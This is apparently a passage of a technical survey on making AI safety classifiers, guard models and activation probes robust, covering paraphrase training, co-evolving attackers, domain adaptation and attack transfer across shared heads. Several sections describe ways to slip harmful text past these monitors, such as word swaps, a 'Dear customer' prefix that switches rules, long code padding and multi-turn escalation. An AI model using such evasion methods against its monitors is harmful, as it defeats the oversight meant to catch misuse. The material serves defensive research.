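Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. They took texts from ToxiGen, a collection about hate speech, and generated and filtered the paraphrases as in their tests. If p_i is the guard's probability that paraphrase i is safe, training minimises the average distance from a common target:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

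This averages over paraphrases instead of taking the maximum, and Pinneri and Louizos say the method addresses natural variation in wording, not attacks.

The target p̂ comes from the guard's own scores, so the method needs no labels. Using the mean as the target had pushed verdicts towards "safe", so the target instead depends on how the scores are spread. It is the 25th percentile if a few scores are much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few are much lower, and around the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.37, but the target is 0.12, so training pulls the two high scores down towards the others.

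This method works if most of the guard's scores for a text are right. If the guard rates four paraphrases of a threat as safe and only the fifth as unsafe, the training target is a high safety score, and training moves the one correct score towards "safe".

The table shows each guard model before and after training. The first results column gives the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict, averaged over three confidence bands. Accuracy is measured on a separate set of answers labelled by people. The last column covers texts confidently rated safe and then paraphrased in styles absent from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk.

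| Guard model | Flips | Accuracy | Flips from "safe", new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
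| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

After training on perturbed inputs, flips became rarer for every model, and accuracy rose for five of the six. The ShieldGemma models flipped much less often but were still wrong about half the time.

The main results don't include a false positive rate. The closest substitute is the last column, which got worse for three of the six models. Some of the flips from safe to unsafe may correct cases where the guard had wrongly passed harmful text, but at least one looks like a new false positive. Llama Guard had rated "Don't let anyone in" unsafe and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", safe at 0.90. After training, the second sentence scored 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold, although on its own it is ordinary security advice.

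The filter may have let similar pairs into the training data. Its reliability of over 90% on standard sentence pairs applies only to its most confident answers. Of all the pairs it answered "yes" to, only 64% were equivalent.

### An attacker that changes during training

A fixed set of altered texts becomes less useful for training as the classifier learns to handle them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model against an attacker program with a growing pool of strategies for rewriting a prompt while preserving its intent. They started from Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, and used harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another.

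For each prompt in a batch, the attacker tries rewrites on the current guard until one gets the wrong verdict or it runs out of attempts. The guard then trains on that rewrite, or on the last attempt if none succeeded, using the original prompt's label. The loss gives equal weight to the rewritten and original prompts. The result of each attempt also influences which strategies the attacker tries next.

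The attacker also rewrites harmless prompts to try to get the guard to flag them. Training on these rewrites makes the guard distinguish a disguised harmful request from a harmless one in the same disguise. Otherwise, it could learn that any elaborate or strangely formatted prompt is an attack.

The finished model, DARWIN-Guard, caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine test collections, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the best other guard model. Qi and colleagues also trained versions with the same budget and number of samples. One trained on a fixed set of rewrites made by the final attacker caught 89.6%. Generating new rewrites during training with the same 200 strategies raised this to 92.5%. Letting the attacker evolve along with the guard added the last 2.5 points.

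They also kept some families of attacks out of training. These succeeded against an early version of the guard 54% of the time and still succeeded against the final version 26% of the time. When training used a fixed pool of 50 strategies instead, the final figure was 49%. Training on a wide, changing range of attacks therefore protected against unfamiliar ones better than training on a narrow range.

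DARWIN-Guard passed nearly 100% of prompts in six collections of ordinary harmless text. It did worse on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, passing 97.6% in one collection and 80.0% in another, but still did better than the best other guard, which passed 94.0% and 59.0%. Its harmless training prompts came from a collection designed to expose unnecessary refusals, which probably helped on these two tests.

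Removing parts of the training shows how much the harmless prompts matter:

| Training | Passed, everyday questions | Passed, harmless prompts resembling harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts not rewritten | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full method, so a developer who looked only at missed attacks would have preferred them. The version trained without harmless prompts flagged over 40% of questions about everyday physical tasks. Even the full method flagged 1.2% of them, twelve times Cunningham and colleagues' target of 0.1%.

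## Training one representation for several domains

A classifier can fail on unaltered text that comes from a different source than its training data. Markov and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's moderation model on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on production traffic, the text that passes through OpenAI's products. It scored 0.063 out of a possible 1 at detecting self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production texts to the training data raised the score to 0.621, so the original training data was at least partly responsible for the low score.

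This scale is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are disallowed, and recall is the share of disallowed texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises recall but usually lowers precision. The score is the average precision over all levels of recall.

### Different texts and different rules

The production texts were usually much longer than the public ones, and many contained worked examples for a language model to imitate. The public texts often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Short public texts can also teach a classifier misleading cues. For example, the OpenAI model gave high hate scores to texts containing the # sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

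Sources also differ in their base rate, the share of texts that are disallowed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of disallowed texts and flags 1% of allowed ones. If one text in ten is disallowed, 91% of its flags are correct. If one in a thousand is disallowed, only 8% of its flags are correct, even though the classifier is just as good at telling the two kinds of text apart.

The labelling rules may also change between domains. Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. Their model did better in all four comparable categories on texts labelled under OpenAI's rules, but Perspective did better in four of five categories on a collection of toxic comments labelled under other rules. The comparison is inexact because some of the categories match only roughly.

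Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, separate a change in the texts from a change in the rules. Write P₁ and P₂ for the texts of two domains, y₁(x) and y₂(x) for the correct label of text x under each domain's rules, and err₁ and err₂ for a classifier's ordinary error in each. They prove that

$$\text{err}_2(f) \le \text{err}_1(f) + d(P_1, P_2) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_1}|y_1(x) - y_2(x)|,\; \mathbb{E}_{P_2}|y_1(x) - y_2(x)|\big\}$$

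The middle term measures how much the distribution of texts differs between the two domains, counting only differences that could affect classifiers of the type in use. The last term measures how often the two domains' rules give different results, and it is zero if the rules are the same.

A forum might let users recommend shares, while a bank forbids this on its help desk. If 4% of the bank's messages recommend shares and the rules otherwise agree, a classifier that applies the forum's rules perfectly gets 4% of the bank's messages wrong. A developer can measure how the bank's messages differ from the forum's by collecting unlabelled messages from the bank, but needs labelled messages or the bank's written policy to find out how the rules differ.

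### A critic that guesses the domain

Domain-adversarial training is meant to shrink the middle term by making the domains look alike to the classifier. The developer adds a second small network, the critic, to the usual encoder and task head. The critic predicts which domain each text came from, using the encoder's representations of texts from both domains. The developer trains the critic to predict correctly and the encoder to make it fail, while also training the encoder and task head to give correct verdicts.

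In the version that Markov and colleagues used, the critic c gives every representation z(x) a number, and its loss is the gap between the two domains' averages:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_1}\, c(z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_2}\, c(z(x)) \,\Big|$$

The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, heads}} \Big\{ L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\text{critic}} L_{\text{critic}} \Big\}$$

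with λ = 0.01. Suppose the average representation is (0.9, 0.6) on the forum and (0.4, 0.8) at the bank. A critic with weights 1 and −1 gives averages of 0.3 and −0.4, a gap of 0.7. Weights of 10 and −10 would make the gap 7 without separating the domains any better. To prevent such inflation, Markov and colleagues clipped every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01. The best linear critic then has a gap of 0.007, and the encoder can reduce it only by bringing the averages together. Their real critic had two hidden layers, so it could also detect domains that differed in ways other than their averages.

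With this limit, the largest gap approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other. Earlier critics output the probability that a text came from one domain. When such a critic easily tells the domains apart, its gradient almost vanishes and the encoder has almost nothing to learn from, just as an attacker has little gradient to follow when a classifier is overconfident. Markov and colleagues found training more stable with the Wasserstein critic.

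Domain-adversarial training leaves the messages unchanged and takes its maximum over the critic's weights, whereas adversarial training on edited inputs takes it over altered versions of a message. If the encoder gives "buy stolen cards" the same representation on the forum and at the bank, the toy classifier flags it in both places with a score of 0.45. Replacing *stolen* with *taken* and *cards* with *plastic* still gets the message past the classifier in both places. The method therefore gives no guarantee against edited text, and Markov and colleagues list typos and deliberately altered words among their model's weaknesses.

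### What the critic gained at OpenAI

The OpenAI model replaces the output layer of a small language model with eight heads. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. Each head has its own hidden layer. Markov and colleagues found that this kept categories from interfering with one another better than a single deep layer with eight outputs did.

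Training the critic requires only the source of each text, so it could use 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The table shows scores on production traffic for six categories, each averaged over three training runs. The production-label columns also include the synthetic examples.

| Category | Public data | Public data, critic | With production labels | With production labels, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
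| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Average of all eight | 0.385 | 0.532 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

The critic helped most when the developers had no labels from production. Once they had 60,000, the critic added little on average and slightly lowered the scores for hate, violence and sexual content. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find a representation that worked very well for both sources. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The labels helped much more than the critic, so it was important to choose the right texts to label.

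Random sampling is a poor way to choose texts for labelling, because only 0.09% of random production texts contained self-harm. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model's scores guide the selection. They combined a random sample with texts that scored above a threshold and texts that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. This raised the share with self-harm to 1.85%, or about 37 in 2,000. About 40% of the selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. After three rounds of labelling about 2,000 texts each, the model had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples. However, a disguised message that the model scores near zero can enter the sample only through the random part.

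Before each release, people inside OpenAI also looked for failures by hand, which is called red-teaming. They found the problem with the # sign and saw that the model gave high hate scores to texts such as "I hate black cats!" To correct this, the team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either demographic groups or random objects. Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples to the public data raised the model's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding the critic as well lowered that score to 0.476, even though it raised the average over all categories from 0.458 to 0.533.

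OpenAI has since replaced this model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced the current one, which is based on GPT-4o and accepts both text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories and attributes the training data to active learning, expert labelling and synthetic text. It doesn't mention a domain critic, though it refers to Markov and colleagues' work for further details. On public test data, the new model scores 0.832 for harassment, up from 0.619, but 0.790 for hate, about the same as the old model's 0.797. In its developer guide, *Moderation*, OpenAI warns that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibrating as it updates the model.

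### Shared and private parts

A single encoder trained against a critic has to discard whatever distinguishes the domains, including clues that help with the task. *What's in a Domain?* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) avoids this by giving each text two representations. One comes from a shared network, and the critic is trained to predict the domain from it. The other comes from a private network and can keep domain-specific information. The classifier takes both as input.

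In their first design, each domain has its own private network, and training solves

$$\min_{\text{networks, classifier}}\; \max_{\text{critic}}\;\; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

L_domain is the critic's loss when it predicts the domain from the shared representation. Training adjusts the critic to lower this loss and the shared network to raise it. The second design uses one private network for all domains and trains it to predict the domain, which encourages that network to hold the information that training against the critic removes from the shared representation.

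They tested both designs on identifying the language of a document and on judging product reviews. The test texts came from sources or product types absent from training. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Language | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.7% | 83.6% |
| One network, critic | 92.8% | 83.5% |
| Shared network and one private network per domain | 93.7% | 83.5% |
| The same, with critic | 94.9% | 84.1% |
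| Shared network and one private network in all, critic and domain prediction | 94.4% | 84.4% |

Li, Baldwin and Cohn's critic barely helped the single network but did help when the model also had private components. The OpenAI model's critic helped much more, probably because it was trained on unlabelled texts from the traffic the model would face. The first critic was trained only on texts from the training domains. On medical documents, which resembled none of these domains, it lowered the single network's accuracy from 93.1% to 90.2%.

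The design with separate private networks needs a rule for choosing one when a text comes from an unknown domain. Li, Baldwin and Cohn tried each network and kept the most confident answer, which was only 0.8 points less accurate than choosing with hindsight. This rule would be risky for a safety classifier. If the forum's network classifies a message as disallowed with 60% confidence and the bank's classifies it as harmless with 95% confidence, the message passes. An attacker would need to mislead only one private network, as long as its wrong answer was the most confident. An operator who knows where the message came from can avoid this risk by choosing the network in advance.

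### Minimising the loss of the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't try to make domains look alike. It trains the classifier to do as well as possible on whichever group of texts currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies q_g by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the group's current loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It updates the classifier using these weights. If the forum and the bank start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, a step with η = 1 raises the bank's weight from 0.50 to 0.65. The bank's weight keeps growing as long as its loss exceeds the forum's. The weighting adds less than 5% to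 training time.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data, because once the loss is near zero on every group, the worst group's loss is about the same as the others'. This happened with BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group's training pairs, but only 65.7% and 66.4% on its test pairs. Stopping training early kept the networks from memorising. Group DRO then reached 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, though its average accuracy was lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%. Sampling every group equally often did worse than ordinary training, with 64.8% on the worst group.

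The clearest test on safety data uses CivilComments, a collection of 450,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. The test divides comments into 16 groups by which of eight demographic identities they mention and whether they are toxic (*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, 2021). A classifier that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity does badly on harmless comments about that identity.

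In *WILDS* (2020), a classifier with ordinary training was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 70.0%. CORAL, which penalises differences in the domains' average representations and in how their features vary together, reached 65.6%. *WILDS* attributes this gain to sampling the minority groups more often, which its version of CORAL also did, so the result may not show that making domains alike helps.

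The benefit didn't extend to domains missing from the training data. *WILDS* tested star-rating prediction on new reviewers, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8% with ordinary training and 53.3% with group DRO. On code completion in new software projects, accuracy was 67.9% with ordinary training and 65.9% with group DRO. Developers therefore can't rely on group DRO to prepare a forum's classifier for a bank's messages if none were in the training data.

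Group DRO doesn't alter texts, but a developer could combine it with training on edits by putting the search inside each domain's average:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\Big[\max_{x' \in S_g(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),\, y)\Big]$$

This objective is worst-domain robust error with a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes. S_g is the perturbation set for domain g. None of the results above come from testing this combination.

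### When domains should not look alike

Zhao and colleagues object that a representation can look the same in every domain, allow perfect decisions in one and still fail completely in another. Consider two kinds of message under opposite rules:

| Message | Forum | Bank help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an account number | Disallowed | Allowed |
| Recommends a share | Allowed | Disallowed |

Suppose requests for account numbers and share recommendations each make up half the messages in both domains, and every message at the bank begins with "Dear customer". An ordinary encoder can keep the greeting, and the classifier can use it to decide which rules apply. A critic can also use the greeting to identify the domain, so domain-adversarial training teaches the encoder to remove it. Each kind of message then gets the same verdict in both domains, and that verdict is wrong in one of them,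 so the error rates in the two domains always add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect on the forum gets every message at the bank wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result with points on a line, where an error-free rule exists until the encoder makes the domains match.

Different label rates cause errors even if both domains have the same rules. Suppose 30% of the forum's messages are disallowed and 2% of the bank's. If the representations match perfectly, a single head flags the same share of messages in both. If it flags 10%, it is wrong on at least 20% of the forum's messages and 8% of the bank's. These two minimum error rates add up to 28 percentage points for any flagged share between 2% and 30%, and to more outside that range.

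Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers representations that match imperfectly. Let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the labels in the two domains and Z₁ and Z₂ for the representations. If the labels are at least as far apart as the representations, then

$$\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_1, Y_2) - d_{JS}(Z_1, Z_2)\big)^2$$

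For the forum and bank, with perfect matching, this bound guarantees only that the total error is at least about 6%, while direct counting gives a minimum of 28%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. The bound also holds if each domain has its own encoder, as long as the domains share a single head.

The experiments tested the idea on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different label rates. Accuracy on the new collection rose for about the first ten training iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. This fits the theory but doesn't show how large the effect is for text.

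The critic improved OpenAI's results, but this doesn't contradict the objection. With λ at 0.01, the matching was probably far from complete, and the bound is weak when the encoder leaves the domains distinguishable. A model trained without labelled production texts also makes so many errors on them that some loss from matching may be worth accepting. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks texts, so it doesn't directly measure the errors in the bound.

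### Separate heads or a written policy

One way to handle different label rates is to match the domains within each label, so that each domain can have its own share of allowed and disallowed messages. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach. It would bring disallowed forum messages close to disallowed bank messages, and do the same for allowed messages. Opposite rules remain a problem, because a request for an account number belongs with the disallowed messages in one domain and the allowed messages in the other.

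Private heads handle opposite rules more directly. Suppose the shared representation of a request for an account number is (1, 0) and that of a share recommendation is (0, 1). A forum head with weights 1 and −1 flags the first message and passes the second, while a bank head with weights −1 and 1 does the reverse. Both classify the messages correctly, even though the representation contains no information about the domain. Zhao and colleagues' bound doesn't apply because it assumes a single head. However, each head needs labelled messages from its own domain and can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. The OpenAI model's eight heads don't serve this purpose because they cover categories and all receive the same traffic.

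With private heads, the operator chooses which domain's rules apply. If the classifier instead infers the domain from the text, a forum user can get a request for someone's account number judged under the bank's rules by starting it with "Dear customer".

Another approach is to give the classifier the policy along with the message, as with Llama Guard, so that the same text can get different verdicts under different rules. 01net's *gpt-oss-safeguard, il nuovo passo di OpenAI verso la sicurezza open-source* describes two open models that OpenAI released for this purpose. They reason step by step about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. Developers can change the rules without retraining the model or collecting thousands of labelled examples, which suits domains where such examples are scarce. OpenAI already used a similar internal system, called Safety Reasoner, for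 sensitive content such as biology and self-harm. According to 01net, traditional classifiers are still faster and cheaper.

This approach moves some of the difficulty from labelling texts to writing rules. According to Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026), OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026 after finding that even experienced teams struggled to turn safety goals into precise rules. A vague policy can leave gaps or block too much. Even a precise policy only specifies which content to flag, and the model must still recognise that content after an attacker rewords it.

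## How one perturbation affects every classifier that shares a representation

An edit that moves a shared representation can change the scores of several classifier heads at once. If the heads are linear, the angle between two heads' weight vectors determines how much an attack on one transfers to the other.

### The angle between two heads

Write w_A and w_B for the weights of two heads. Among all steps of length ε in the representation, the one that lowers head A's score most runs directly against w_A. It changes head B's score by

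$$\Delta_B = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|} = -\varepsilon\,\|w_B\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w_A and w_B. No step of length ε can lower B's score by more than ε‖w_B‖, so cos θ is the share of B's own worst case that an attack on A causes.

Suppose head A has the toy classifier's weights, (2, 1), head B has weights (1, 2), and head C has weights (1, −2). All three weight vectors have length √5. Since w_A · w_B is 4, the cosine between them is 4/5, and an attack on A lowers B's score by 80% as much as an equally large attack on B would. Since w_A · w_C is zero, the attack doesn't change C's score. If the cosine were negative, the attack on A would raise the other head's score and might cause it to flag the message.

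An attacker who edits text can't choose any direction, only those that the permitted edits provide. These are the effects of the earlier word swaps on "buy stolen cards":

| Swap | Change in representation | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *buy* to *get* | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| *stolen* to *taken* | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| *cards* to *plastic* | (−0.1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
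| The last two together | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

The two swaps that get the message past head A happen to shift the shared representation in exactly the opposite direction to A's weights, so B's score falls by 80% as much as A's and C's stays the same. Replacing *buy* with *get* is the least useful swap against A but the most useful against C. A search aimed at A would never choose it, so a tester who attacked only A could conclude that C is robust without having attacked it.

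Whether B's decision flips also depends on its starting score. If B scores the original message 0.10, replacing *stolen* alone gets the message past B, while A still flags it with a score of 0.15. An attack can therefore get past a head it wasn't aimed at before it gets past its target.

When there is an encoder between the text and the heads, the angle between the heads' weights may not predict how well an attack transfers. A head with weights w has the gradient Jᵀw at the input, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, and transfer depends on the angle between these gradients. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first number of an embedding by ten and leaves the second unchanged. The gradients are then (20, 1) for A and (10, −2) for C, with a cosine of 0.97. An attack on A does nearly as much damage to C as a direct attack would, even though their weights are at right angles.

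In a real network, J changes from text to text, so a tester has to measure transfer on many texts. Transfer won't always be large, because some attacks mostly exploit the final classifier, as Wu and colleagues found with BERT.

### Separate and joint attacks

A tester should therefore attack each head separately and record every head's score each time. The tester should also attack the heads jointly, because an operator may block a message if any head flags it, and an attacker would then need one text that gets past all of them.

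How much a joint attack costs the attacker again depends on the angle. The table shows the best step of a fixed length against each pair of toy heads, when the attacker wants to lower both scores equally:

| Heads attacked together | Drop in each, as a share of its own worst case |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A and C | 71% |
| B and C | 45% |

Here the attacker can find the best step by adding the two heads' gradients, but only because their weights have the same length. If a developer multiplies head A's weights and constant by ten, its decisions stay the same, but its gradient now dominates the sum. The summed attack on A and C then achieves only 10% of C's worst case. Dividing each gradient by its length before adding restores this to 71%.

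Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found the same problem in image models. Their models looked at photographs of rooms and did three tasks: labelling the object at each pixel, estimating its depth and predicting which way each surface faces. A plain sum of the three losses mostly attacked the labelling task. They fixed this by dividing each task's gradient by its current loss. For a model in which the tasks shared all layers of the main network, these were the average losses in performance over the three tasks:

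| What the attack maximised | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Labelling loss only | 46.65% |
| Surface-direction loss only | 53.36% |
| Depth loss only | 105.74% |
| Plain sum | 58.79% |
| Balanced sum | 88.51% |

(Losses can exceed 100% because some of the measures are errors, which can more than double.) The balanced attack did much better than the plain sum, but the attack on depth alone had the highest average. The balanced attack was the strongest for the other seven models in the comparison, but this exception shows why a joint attack can't replace separate ones.

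Zhang and colleagues also measured how transfer changes as the tasks share more layers. They divided the average damage to the other two tasks by the damage to the attacked task. From sharing no layers to sharing all of them, this ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on labelling, from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface direction and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth. They compared only six models, one for each level of sharing, so the exact figures could easily differ in another set of models.

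Protection also carried over between tasks. Adversarial training with the balanced attack cut the damage from that attack from 88.51% to 16.64%. Training against attacks on surface direction alone achieved most of that reduction, cutting the damage to 29.26%. These figures compare each model with its own performance before the attack, so they don't include any accuracy lost on unaltered images because of the training.

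### Whether extra tasks make an encoder more robust

If sharing spreads damage, a developer might prefer a separate encoder for each category. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that sharing has the opposite effect. They considered an attacker who wants to raise the average loss over M tasks. The gradients of different tasks point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average has a shorter gradient than the individual tasks do. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their formula for the vulnerability of the average loss simplifies to

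$$V \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

With eight unrelated tasks, the vulnerability falls to 35% of its value for one task. If the correlation between the tasks is 0.5, it falls only to 75%, and if the correlation is 1, it doesn't fall at all. Categories such as hate and harassment probably depend on many of the same features of a text, so adding safety heads may reduce the vulnerability only slightly.

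The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who wants to defeat only one head. Someone trying to get a fraudulent message past a filter, for example, may not care what the self-harm head does. For toy heads A and C, averaging shortens the gradient from 2.24 to 1.58, but an attack on A alone still lowers A's score by 2.24ε. Extra tasks can help against this attacker only if they change what the encoder learns, and it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

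Mao and colleagues trained 110 models on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs labeled for many tasks. Each model was trained on one of 11 main tasks and one of the ten others. The researchers attacked only the main task, changing each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. In 90 models, performance on the main task under attack was better than in a model trained on that task alone, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10.23%. Performance on unaltered images improved in 70 models.

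Even with the improvement, the model often still performed poorly under attack. On street scenes, a model trained only to label objects scored 48.58 on clean images and 10.15 under a 100-step attack. Adding a second task, reconstructing the image, raised the attacked score to only 11.22. Mao and colleagues also combined extra tasks with adversarial training, which improved the labelling score by a further 2.40 points.

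Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the work with 935 models on the same 11 tasks in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021). They confirmed the benefit when the attack limited the total length of the perturbation, but not when it limited the change in each pixel. Attacks that could change pixels by more than 4 levels also removed any reliable benefit. With larger encoders, 80% of the models trained on two tasks were more vulnerable than single-task models when one task was attacked.

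The weights given to the tasks in training may explain part of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues gave the extra task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues started with equal weights. When the second team switched to weights that earlier researchers had tuned for accuracy, the extra tasks seemed to help after all. The table shows how much the labelling error rose under attack, relative to the error on clean images:

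| Attack | Labelling alone | Second task, equal weights | Second task, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack | 82% | 86–97% | 52–58% |
| Attack that adapts its step size | 89% | 88–92% | 88–93% |

The apparent gain disappeared against the stronger attack. Ghamizi and colleagues had suspected that the tuned weights made gradients less informative without making the model harder to fool. Overconfidence had a similar effect in Raina and colleagues' text classifier. Mao and colleagues used gradient attacks with a fixed step size, so some of their gain may also come from less informative gradients.

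Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that which tasks share an encoder matters more than how many do. They prove an upper limit on how much the vulnerability of the summed loss can grow when the attacker adds another task. With equal weights, this limit depends on the vulnerability of the new task and of the most vulnerable existing task, not on the number of tasks. In their tests, adding the labelling task often caused most of the increase.

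To avoid training every combination, they suggest testing combinations on a smaller encoder first. The correlation between vulnerability on the small and large encoders was 0.94. This may overstate how well the method works, because the calculation pools main tasks with very different levels of vulnerability. A small encoder could rank the main tasks correctly and still fail to identify the best partner for each. In *GAT*, Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later built extra tasks into adversarial training, with a penalty on the curvature of the gradients across tasks.

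Both teams studied images, so their results don't apply directly to text. Most of their tasks give a value for every pixel, and the attacks changed many pixels slightly, whereas a safety head gives a whole message one score and the attacker replaces tokens. A direct test would train the same text encoder once with a single head and once with several, then attack the same head in both with the same edits and number of queries. Until a developer has run this test on their own model, the number of heads is not evidence that the model is robust.

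### Probes on a frozen model

Probes are an extreme case of sharing, because several can read the same chatbot's activations. The developer trains only the probe and leaves the chatbot's weights frozen, so adding a probe takes little compute and can't affect the others. But adversarial training can then adjust only the probe, which can't separate a harmful message from a harmless one with the same activations.

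A probe also has to cope with inputs unlike those in its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short texts and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by combining a request with large amounts of computer code. They also tested conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed and the share of harmless inputs that it flagged:

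| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Flagged, long | Flagged, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
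| Attention within short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in a very long prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the suspicious ones. Suppose ten suspicious tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. They make up 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.2% in one of 900,000. The fifth classifier in the table computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so surrounding code can no longer dilute the harmful passage.

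But every extra position adds another chance of a false positive, as every extra check did in erase-and-check. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest score at any single position missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this problem because one odd token can't set off the probe alone.

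Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. A better way of combining token scores achieved nearly the same result without that cost.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The probe with short windows missed about a quarter of the attacks. Prompted Gemini missed half as many but flagged more of the harmless conversations. The difference in harmless conversations flagged is a rough estimate because, judging from the percentages, there were only 61 of them.

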